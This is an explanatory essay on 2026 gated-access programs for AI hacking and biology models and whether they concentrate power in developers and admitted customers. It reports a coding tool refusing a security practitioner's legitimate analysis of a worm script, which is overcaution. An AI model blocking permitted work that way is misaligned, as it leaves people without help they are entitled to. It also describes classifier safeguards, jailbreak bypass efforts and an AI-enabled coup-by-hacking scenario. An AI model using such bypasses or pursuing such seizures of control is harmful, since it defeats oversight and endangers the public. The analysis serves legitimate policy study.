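# Do Capability-Gated AI Access Programs Concentrate Power in Developers and Their Customers?

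## What capability-gated access programs are and how they work

In a capability-gated access program, an AI developer gives a dangerous capability only to customers it has vetted, while others get a restricted version or nothing. Leading American developers adopted the practice in 2026, mainly for hacking and to a lesser extent for biology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, both run such programs. Each company writes its own admission rules, checks the applicants and operates the technical blocks. These rules, checks and blocks form the gate, and whoever controls them is the gatekeeper. An admitted customer is an organisation or person approved to use the gated capability.

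The arrangement is contentious because the private company that controls access also sells the product. Critics argue that it concentrates power in the developer and its approved customers. Defenders answer that somebody has to decide who gets a dangerous tool, and that security professionals have long given limited groups early access to sensitive information.

### Why developers vet people as well as requests

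A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Defenders also routinely look for vulnerabilities and write exploits. A security team that hears of a new flaw may write an exploit to test whether its own systems are vulnerable, then run it again after the repair. Such work is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both protection and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix them or from someone planning a break-in.

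OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this difficulty with a demonstration. A user asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and suggested a harmless scanner. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined when the user asked to run the exploit against a live web address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had given to an even smaller group, built the tool for attacking a live target. The wording of that last request doesn't show whether the user owns the website or has the owner's permission to attack it, so a developer that wants to help honest testers has to know something about who is asking.

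### One model in two versions

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They differ in their classifiers, automated filters that read requests or answers and block those judged dangerous. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to carry out the riskiest requests.

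Fable is a version of the model that any customer can use, with the dangerous capability blocked or limited. Anthropic can lift the blocks one subject at a time. It gave its security partners the model without the cyber filter, and it planned to remove the biology and chemistry filter for biologists but leave the cyber filter on.

The two versions are nearly identical outside the blocked subjects, but customers need approval to use Mythos and not Fable. For the current pair, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on one test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $50 per million of output.

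In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, but the testers did not try to bypass them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so in a paid contest and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the classifiers on all kinds of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, so it aims to make bypasses take enough time and resources that they can be caught.

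The filter also stops legitimate work. Anthropic tuned it to be strict and reported that it triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions, but an average over all users is a poor guide to how often it interrupts people who work in security. A practitioner writing for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Anthropic's coding tool for help reading the installation script of a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that targeted that same tool. The tool refused and pointed to an application form for vetted access. Anthropic has since changed the method. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the later Claude Opus 5 first runs a quick check of the model's internal activity on every request and passes on only the requests it flags. Opus 5 also falls back to the older model less often than Fable 5 did.

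OpenAI's gate has two layers. The outer layer is a filter of the same general kind. The inner one is training, which leads the model itself to refuse certain requests even when the filter is off. The company measured both in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), using an internal set of requests for advanced attack work such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together:

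| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general release | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filter removed for vetted defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, customers gain almost nothing from having the filter removed; the gain comes from the specially trained model. These percentages measure how often the models comply, though, not how well they do the work. On another OpenAI test, which scored models on finding and writing up vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

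### From chosen partners to an application form

OpenAI was first, starting a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Users who verified their identity could do security work with less interference, and researchers who needed more could express interest in an invitation-only program.

Anthropic's first program was far more selective. *Project Glasswing* (2026), launched on April 7, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release generally. The company judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The announcement named 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical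 software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the criterion was that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, so Glasswing would reach well under 1% of them.

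The Fable and Mythos split followed a week later, and Anthropic then had to suspend both models for a time under a US export-control order. In August Anthropic tried another way of widening access, sharing the model's results without giving users direct access to it. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Customers on its Enterprise plan could now have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

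On October 6 Anthropic replaced selection by invitation with an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, open to applications. An earlier program of that name had offered one level of access to the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. The new one has three tiers, and Glasswing's members moved into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as they stood at the beginning of December 2026:

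| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
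| Proof | Identity or business verification, description of the work | The same, plus evidence of professional testing and stricter security controls | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

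All three tiers include the same model, Mythos, but higher tiers have looser filters. Some uses are forbidden at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for the Specialized tier.

Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee a place, and Anthropic keeps a good deal of discretion over whom it admits. The October text of its *Cyber Verification Program* lets the company reject an organisation on broader grounds, such as if the organisation's main business is outside defence, if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, or if the law where it operates might force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

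### OpenAI's tiers and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reorganised its own program on August 10 under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outer filter. Daybreak Red, which needs separate approval, adds the specially trained Cyber models. Security architect Alex Goller told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*) that Blue closed a gap exposed by a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, where responders had been unable to use frontier models. OpenAI was investigating at the time how its own tools had carried out the attack.

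OpenAI opened both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations, while Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest tier. OpenAI checks identity and account security, monitors use and requires legal attestations. Since September 1, individual members have also had to use hardware security keys.

OpenAI restricted both who could use GPT-6 Astra first and what most users could do with it. Astra, released on September 3, was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited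 set of Daybreak organisations got Astra first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. The version for everyone else blocked advanced work such as writing exploits, a restriction designed to last longer than the Daybreak organisations' head start.

The newest gated model is GPT-6 Cyber, a security-tuned version of Astra that OpenAI released on November 5 to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of that tier to follow. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures. GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol belongs to the previous generation, so the gap reflects both the security training and a better underlying model. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and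 GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%, while Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives 42.4% for Astra itself. If the test conditions match, most of the improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber was already present in Astra, behind its safeguards.

At the start of December, a security team could apply to either company without an invitation. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with Blue. Every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber but must meet a further requirement for GPT-6 Cyber.

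### The life-science programs

Biology poses the same dual-use problem. In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which are used to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this task without being trained for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, a much broader restriction than its earlier block on bioweapons questions.

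Researchers who need the full model can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the program was announced with those models in September. Admission to the cyber program does not loosen the biology filter. OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research and drug discovery, which Claw Times lists alongside the company's gated cyber models.

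### A small firm applies

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm is three years old and has six employees. Its clients, mostly regional hospitals, hire it to break into their systems and report how it got in. It has no industry accreditation and has never been publicly credited with discovering a vulnerability. The firm wants to use Mythos for its daily work, which requires Red Team Access because Defense Access does not cover penetration testing.

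Anthropic's rules limit companies on Claude's Team plan to Defense Access, so the firm must first move to an Enterprise account or to Claude Console, the platform for software developers. An administrator then submits a single application with the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm must also attest to these security controls: phishing-resistant logins, access keys replaced at least every seven days, company-domain accounts, devices under its own control, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks on staff.

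Then it has to prove that it is a testing firm. Any one of four credentials would do: authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities; full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams; a recent CVE credit; or a testing accreditation such as CREST. Our firm has none of these, so it must take the route for smaller firms, which requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A six-person firm can probably meet these requirements, but a consultant working alone has no second tester and would need one of the four credentials in the business's own name.

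Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but reviews currently take longer. While it waits, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm can reapply after seven days. If Anthropic approves it, six people are well within the limit of 75, but the firm may add only members of the team named in its application.

The testing firm still cannot use Mythos for a paying client, because approval covers only a company's own code, products and infrastructure. Client work requires a second application, which the firm can file only after the first is approved and which takes about a week. The firm would register its testing as a "managed service", meaning that its own staff operate Claude and the hospital receives a finished report they have reviewed, never the model's raw output. Each additional service needs its own approval, and serving clients without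 one is grounds for removal. Anthropic does not yet accept applications to sell tools that would let hospitals question the model themselves.

According to the published targets, the whole process takes about three weeks, plus the time the firm spends gathering documents and tightening its security. That is not an extreme burden for a serious business. But Anthropic decides at two points whether the firm may use the model in its work, and it can later narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

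### Two different kinds of power

On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a "new power center in cybersecurity", in which AI companies help decide which defenders may use the strongest tools. It added that competitive advantage now comes partly from access to models. These are separate claims, but people who argue about gated access often treat them as one.

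One concerns the developer's power over its customers and applicants. Anthropic can set conditions for the six-person firm, delay or refuse its access, and change the terms after the firm has built its work around Mythos. How much power this gives Anthropic depends on whether the firm could get something as good from OpenAI or anyone else, what switching would cost, and how Anthropic uses its discretion.

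The other concerns the power of admitted customers over those left out, such as the firm's power over a competitor across town that applied and was rejected, or the power of a bank that can search its systems with Mythos over one that cannot. This power depends on how much better admitted customers do their work, how long the others have to wait, and whether the benefits reach them anyway, for instance through repairs to software that everybody uses.

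Either kind of power could exist without the other. If five developers sold equally good tools and vetted customers in the same way, no single developer could dictate terms, but a firm that failed the checks would fall behind. If Anthropic alone had such a tool and admitted every testing firm that asked, no firm would have an edge over its rivals, but all of them would depend on Anthropic. The usual proposal for making these programs fairer is to let more people in. This directly addresses the gap between customers and outsiders, but it may also leave more businesses relying on the developer that controls access.

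## The argument that the developer becomes an essential intermediary

Critics who treat the two kinds of power as one do so because they think one leads to the other. They argue that a developer that controls something its customers need can dictate terms to them, and that the customers it admits then pull ahead of those it turns away. In this account, the developer becomes an essential intermediary, a party that others must go through because no adequate substitute exists.

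### The case in steps

Different critics make different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Organisations need the capability to defend themselves. *Fact to test: how much worse they do without it.*
2. Few developers can supply it. *Fact to test: how close other models come, and how soon.*
3. The developer chooses who gets it. *Known: the published terms of the programs give developers this choice.*
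4. Organisations that need the capability have to court the developer. *Known for the spring of 2026; most can now fill in an application form.*
5. Admitted customers build their work around the model and cannot easily leave. *Fact to test: what a move costs in money, time and new approvals.*
6. The developer can then set terms that its customers would otherwise refuse. *An inference from the shortage of suppliers and the cost of leaving. Whether any developer has done this is a further fact to test.*
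7. Admitted customers outpace their rivals. *Fact to test: how large the advantage is, and how long it lasts.*

The argument doesn't depend on all of these steps. A developer can dictate terms if its customers either have no alternative or would find it expensive to leave. Evidence that customers can switch easily would therefore weaken the argument but not refute it.

The claim that defenders need the model is in some tension with the claim that few developers can supply it. A bank urgently needs Mythos to search its systems mainly because attackers may soon have a similar model. But if attackers can soon get one from a rival developer or as a free download, the bank probably can too. The argument is therefore strongest during the capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others matching it.

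Critics can reply that a short lag still matters, because any flaw the bank fails to fix in those months will be there when the attackers arrive. Each new generation of models also starts another lag, so a developer that kept reaching new capabilities first could hold a strong position almost continuously, even if it never had any single capability to itself for long.

### Power as the other side's dependence

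*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) is a classic sociological account of why being needed gives someone power, meant to cover everything from children's friendships to treaties between nations. Emerson objected to treating power as something a person or group has. The same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so calling someone powerful means little without specifying over whom.

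He bases power on dependence. A customer's dependence on a developer rises with how much the customer wants what the developer controls, and falls with how easily the customer can get it elsewhere, taking into account what the alternatives cost. The developer's power over the customer is the amount of resistance from the customer that the developer could overcome. Emerson sets power equal to dependence, and does so in both directions:

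- the developer's power over the customer = the customer's dependence on the developer
- the customer's power over the developer = the developer's dependence on the customer

If the first quantity is larger, the developer's power advantage equals the difference. Emerson gives no formula for combining want and availability into a single number, and regards how they combine as an empirical question.

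The critics' steps fit this account closely. Defensive need makes customers want the model, a shortage of suppliers makes it hard to get elsewhere, and lock-in makes any alternative harder to switch to. The account also explains why Anthropic has more power over some customers than others. Google and the six-person testing firm may want the same model, but Google builds its own AI models and can offer Anthropic far more than the testing firm's modest fee, including repairs to a browser that much of the world uses.

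Emerson treats power as a potential that becomes visible only when the stronger party demands something the weaker one would rather not give. A developer that has treated all its customers decently may therefore still have a great deal of power over them. That power is better measured by what alternatives the customers have, and how difficult or expensive those would be to use, than by looking for abuses in the developer's record.

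The power also extends beyond the subject of the relationship. In one of Emerson's examples, a person lets someone he depends on for love and respect draw him into crimes he would normally resist. A bank that depends on a developer for its security might pay a higher price, but it might also accept closer monitoring of its work or agree to appear in the developer's advertising.

Emerson thought that unequal relationships tend to be unstable, and he identified four changes that make them more equal. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, or find another source. It can also make the stronger party value the relationship more, often by conferring status. Or it can join with others in the same position, so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. A bank, for example, could spend more on ordinary security, buy from OpenAI, become Anthropic's showcase customer,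 or bargain jointly with other banks.

In one of his examples, every home builder in a community depends on a single lender. The builders would welcome a new lender, so the monopoly creates an opening for competitors. But a second lender helps only the builders it agrees to lend to. Similarly, security teams can already apply to a second developer, but an applicant that both developers reject still has no alternative.

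Customers may also get used to the developer's demands, which leaves the imbalance of power unchanged. Emerson calls this cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its habits or values so that the demands hurt less. A testing firm that is used to replacing its access keys every week and running background checks on staff may hardly notice these conditions, but it still depends on the developer as much as before and remains exposed to whatever the developer asks for next.

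### An invented bank

In this invented example, a bank expects to lose $40 million a year to security breaches without a model of this kind, $25 million with a rival's model and $20 million with the gated one. For simplicity, suppose that either model costs almost nothing to run, so a rival that sells at cost charges almost nothing.

If there is no rival, the bank will pay up to $20 million a year for the gated model, because that is how much the model saves it. If a rival sells a model at cost, the bank will pay at most $5 million, because the gated model saves it only $5 million more than the rival's does. Now suppose the bank has connected the gated model to its code and procedures, and moving to the rival's would cost $3 million. The developer can then charge up to $8 million in the first year before the bank would switch, because switching would mean giving up the $5 million in extra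 savings and paying $3 million for the move.

| Situation | First-year cost to the bank without the gated model | Most the developer could extract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rival | $40m | $20m |
| Rival priced at cost | $25m | $5m |
| Rival priced at cost, and leaving costs $3m | $28m | $8m |

Competition from the rival cuts the developer's maximum price by three quarters, and lock-in restores a small part of that. When the two products are nearly equal, lock-in accounts for most of the developer's power. If the bank expected to lose only $21 million with the rival's model, the gated one would be worth $1 million more, but the developer could still charge up to $4 million because of the cost of leaving.

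The $3 million is a one-off expense, so the developer can't collect it every year from a bank that plans ahead. A bank that compared costs over three years would accept about $1 million extra a year, for a total of $6 million.

The rival also has to be willing to serve the bank. If it gates its own model and rejects the bank's application, the bank has no alternative, and the developer's maximum returns to $20 million however good the rival's model is. Repairs to shared software lower that maximum. If other companies use the gated model to fix programs that every bank runs, a bank without any model might expect to lose $32 million instead of $40 million. With the other figures unchanged, the most the developer could extract without a rival would fall to $12 million.

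The developer may well charge less than any of these amounts. In June, Mythos 5 cost the same per token as Fable 5, so Anthropic was not charging a premium for admission through the token price. But a low price also gives the bank more to lose from exclusion. If the gated model is almost free and a rival's model is available, being rejected initially costs the bank $5 million a year, and being expelled after adopting the model costs it $8 million in the first year. The developer still has the power that Emerson describes, and could use it to get something other than money.

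### Seeking access and shutting out rivals

Axios reported on June 9, 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure were rushing to get frontier models for their products and daily work. Anthropic was preparing a formal access program but had given no launch date, so organisations without access had no regular way to get it.

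The lobbying is good evidence that organisations valued access and thought asking might help, but weaker evidence that they had no substitute. Participation came with usage credits, and companies will lobby for free early use of a strong product even if a decent alternative exists.

Axios also pointed to the commercial appeal of selective access, which lets the two companies earn money from dangerous hacking tools while keeping them from criminals, as the companies consider going public. In June, it was not yet clear whether approved users would find flaws and build products that others couldn't match.

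Soon after Project Glasswing began, Madhavi Singh turned the worry about rivals into an antitrust argument in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication about competition. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids separate firms from combining to restrain trade. Singh thinks Glasswing is clearly a joint action by its members and argues that it could break this law in two ways.

The exclusive access arrangement might be a concerted refusal to deal, in which firms jointly withhold something from others. Such refusals can be illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their effect on competition in the particular case. Singh points out that Google could use Mythos to secure its browser, while companies that compete with Google's many businesses could not use it to secure their own products. The group also included CrowdStrike, a large security company, but no smaller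 security firms. She expects the harm to last beyond the period of exclusive access, because attackers might find the excluded companies easier targets once the model became public.

Singh also worries about information sharing. Glasswing's members would exchange technical data and best practices in private, and the US Justice Department's position is that exchanging information can violate antitrust law even if it never leads to explicit price-fixing. She fears that members would start to behave alike in the market, at outsiders' expense, and that their shared practices would become industry standards that newcomers struggle to meet.

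Section 1 concerns joint action, but Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and Singh offers no evidence that Google or CrowdStrike had any say in keeping a competitor out. If they had none, she is describing one company's choice of customers, which is much harder to attack as a cartel. Her refusal argument has weakened further since October, because a small security firm can now apply for the same model.

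The information-sharing argument is stronger. It requires only that competitors exchange more than their security work calls for, though Singh shows that they have the opportunity to do this, not that they have done it. American enforcers had not taken a position by September, when Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a top US official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Singh proposes that the Justice Department review the arrangement. Separately, the essential facilities doctrine could apply even to a developer acting alone.

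### Private decisions about public security

In an essay for The Globe and Mail published a week after Glasswing's launch, David Lie and the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that a private company was deciding on its own which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first. They were more concerned about who makes that decision than about lost sales. If Anthropic overlooks a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say in what it chose to defend.

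They think Anthropic is trying to act responsibly, and they call it sensible to give the largest software vendors early access. Language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel, and these vendors maintain much of that code.

But the same choice leaves out the makers of many medical devices, industrial control systems and programs for regional banks. Mythos is probably less able to find flaws in these products without help, yet an attacker who knows the field could supply what the model lacks. Lie and Schneier doubt that about fifty companies can replace the expertise of the whole research community. To choose whom to admit, the developer has to judge where attacks are likely to come from, and it may not know enough about hospital equipment or power stations to judge this well.

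They also doubted that Mythos was unique. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. By May 2026, Schneier had added in a Guardian article that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable in capability. This weakens the complaint about private decisions, because Anthropic's refusal matters much less if a hospital can buy a comparable model elsewhere. But OpenAI restricts the general version of GPT-5.5, so its customers don't necessarily get comparable access.

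Lie and Schneier partly resolve the difficulty by demanding more information. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings 89% of the time, but it hadn't published how often the model's unfiltered output flagged sound code as vulnerable. A tool that raises thousands of false alarms is far less useful to an organisation without experts to sort through them. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much they were missing, and Anthropic, which had denied them access, held most of the evidence.

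The political version of the argument goes much further. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to take over a state. The report predates Glasswing by a year and concerns systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking.

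Davidson and colleagues identify exclusive access to advanced AI capabilities as a risk factor. If everybody had these capabilities, different groups could keep one another in check. But Davidson and colleagues expect developers to withhold the most dangerous ones, such as advanced hacking, from the public for safety reasons. Access could then narrow further inside the company. Ordinary employees might lose access to the unrestricted model while the chief executive demanded it, citing productivity, or a head of state demanded it, citing national security.

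Their scenario for a coup by hacking starts with an army that has replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous machines. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else finds flaws in many of these machines at once, disables some and takes control of others. If the same AI developer's systems designed most of the machines, a few shared flaws could leave most of them open to attack. The group would need only part of the army if it could stop the rest from intervening. In 1967, just 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

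*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, applies this analysis to Glasswing. It distinguishes the danger posed by the model's abilities from the danger posed by control over which institutions may use it. Glasswing reduces the first danger by letting defenders repair important systems before attackers catch up. But it also leaves Anthropic to decide which infrastructure matters and whom to trust, without any agreed framework. The company controlling access would then be an obvious target for plotters to pressure or infiltrate. On this view, a state that needs an American company's permission to defend its own networks is also not fully sovereign.

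The political version is hard to sustain as an objection to gated access itself, because Davidson and colleagues recommend something very similar. They advise developers to share hacking capabilities first with the people who secure critical systems, and only later more widely. They also strongly oppose leaving a dangerous capability with a single actor. By that standard, it is safer for 200 organisations to be able to use Mythos than for only Anthropic to be able to.

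Their recommendations, however, point to a limit of customer vetting, which does not stop the developer's own executives from using the unrestricted model. They want several parties to monitor defensive work, so that nobody can secretly exploit a flaw instead of repairing it, and they want security controls that bind even the developer's most senior executives. The hacking scenario also depends on armies deploying autonomous machines on a large scale, which is separate from any access program.

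### Which versions need lock-in

The versions of the argument depend on different facts about the market:

| Complaint | Does it need a shortage of suppliers? | Does it need lock-in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer can worsen the terms for admitted customers | Yes, unless leaving is expensive | Yes, unless suppliers are few |
| The developer helps decide who can compete in security (Axios) | Yes | No |
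| Members get a head start on excluded rivals (Singh) | Yes, for as long as the head start lasts | No |
| A private company decides what to defend first (Lie and Schneier) | Largely | No |
| A small group gains exclusive access to hacking tools (Davidson and colleagues) | Yes, and the group needs a large lead | No |

None of the four published versions of the argument depends on lock-in. Lock-in is directly relevant only to the complaint that the developer can exploit customers it has already admitted. A rejected applicant has no integration to rebuild and no contract to leave, so the developer's power over the applicant depends on what alternatives the applicant has. In the bank example, a refusal costs the bank up to $5 million a year if the rival will serve it and up to $20 million if nobody will, regardless of existing customers' switching costs.

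Lock-in could still make these other complaints worse indirectly. If most large banks used one developer and found it expensive to switch, a new supplier would have fewer customers to win and less reason to spend money on catching up. The shortage of suppliers might then last longer, which would hurt rejected applicants.

Easier switching would therefore help some businesses much more than others. A rule that removed the bank's $3 million cost of leaving would cut the most the developer could charge it from $8 million to $5 million. The rule would not immediately help a testing firm that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will approve.

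## The answer from security practice

Defenders of gated access reply that it is an ordinary precaution, which critics have mistaken for a grab for power. When somebody finds a serious flaw in widely used software, the people who can repair it normally hear about it first, and everyone else hears when the repair is ready. They get this head start because one repair protects everyone who uses the software.

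Defenders also need more time than attackers. Paul Vixie chaired the Internet Software Consortium (ISC), the non-profit that made BIND, a program that by his account ran on 90% of the servers that translate internet names into addresses. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the BIND-Member Forum*, Vixie (2001) considered what would happen if both sides learned of a flaw at the same time. Software makers would have to prepare patches (code that repairs the flaw), notify customers and sometimes press new CDs, while attackers would only have to load a ready-made script.

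On this view, equal treatment can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Google and a hospital learn of a flaw in Google's browser on the same day as criminals do. The hospital can't repair the browser, so it is exposed for the next few weeks. If Google hears first, the hospital gets a repaired browser before most attackers know about the flaw.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, applied this reasoning to Mythos in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He called Project Glasswing "really necessary". In April 2026 he expected freely downloadable models to match the leading ones at finding bugs in about six months, after which every ransomware gang could find and exploit flaws cheaply. If he was right, the makers of browsers and operating systems had about six months to fix flaws before those gangs could exploit them, and releasing Mythos to everyone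 would have eliminated that lead.

### From a private report to a public fix

The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it once a fix exists or a deadline passes. It goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher reports the flaw to the software's maintainers.
2. The maintainers confirm it, work out which other products share it, and write a patch.
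3. They send the details and the patch to a limited list of organisations that have promised secrecy. This begins the embargo, the period in which only a chosen group knows of the vulnerability.
4. The organisations on the list adapt the patch to their own products and test it. Some communities also let them install it on their own systems.
5. On the agreed date, the maintainers publish the flaw and the patch together.
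6. Everyone else installs the patch, in a race with attackers who have just read the same announcement.

The Xen Project maintains free software that lets one physical server run many customers' virtual machines. Its *Security policy* allows two working weeks between early notice of a flaw and its publication, and calls for immediate publication if attackers are already using the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a product's maker 90 days before publishing a flaw, as Intel (2018) explained in a letter to the US Congress. Such a deadline stops the maker from using secrecy as an excuse not to fix the flaw.

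Part of Glasswing followed this procedure closely. Anthropic reported flaws it had found with Mythos Preview to the maintainers, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later what it knew. It promised to publish the details once a fix was in place.

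Giving organisations the model itself departs further from established security practice. A company on Xen's list is told about a flaw in software that everyone on the list uses. A Glasswing member received a tool that could search its own private code as well as shared software. When Cisco repairs equipment that thousands of other businesses depend on, the traditional argument for early access applies. When JPMorganChase repairs its internal systems, the bank and its customers benefit, but a rival bank has no use for the patch. To justify admitting one bank before another, the programme's defenders need a separate argument, for example that a successful attack on the larger bank would do more damage to everyone.

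An embargo also ends, and on publication day outsiders learn everything insiders knew. A gated model can keep finding flaws for as long as people write code, and its successor may be gated too. Anthropic's October announcement of its three access tiers covered "new models moving forward" as well as current ones.

Stamos described two possibilities. If Mythos was only one step beyond human ability, there might be a huge but finite number of flaws to find and fix. Early access would then resemble one very long embargo, and restricting access would lose its purpose as the flaws were fixed. But each new model might instead reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, which would give admitted customers a new head start over other organisations with every generation.

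In ordinary vulnerability disclosure, the researcher who found the flaw can publish at the deadline even if the software maker objects. No outsider can impose a similar deadline on an AI developer. Anthropic promised to report publicly on Glasswing within 90 days, but that deadline did not apply to widening access.

### Fairness and the chance of a leak

Maintainers could make an embargo fairer by telling more organisations, but each addition is another possible leak. Suppose that each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. The chance that one of them keeps the secret for a month is 0.995. For *n* organisations over *m* months:

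chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.995^(*n* × *m*)

| Organisations on the list | Two weeks (half a month) | One month | Six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% | 5% | 26% |
| 50 | 12% | 22% | 78% |
| 200 | 39% | 63% | more than 99% |

The risk of a leak depends only on the number of members multiplied by the length of the embargo. Telling 200 organisations two weeks ahead is as risky as telling 50 two months ahead, so a community that wants a more inclusive list can offset the added risk by shortening the embargo. Each new member also adds less risk than the one before. The 51st raises the one-month risk by about 0.4 percentage points and the 201st by about 0.2, because a secret that 200 members already know will probably get out anyway.

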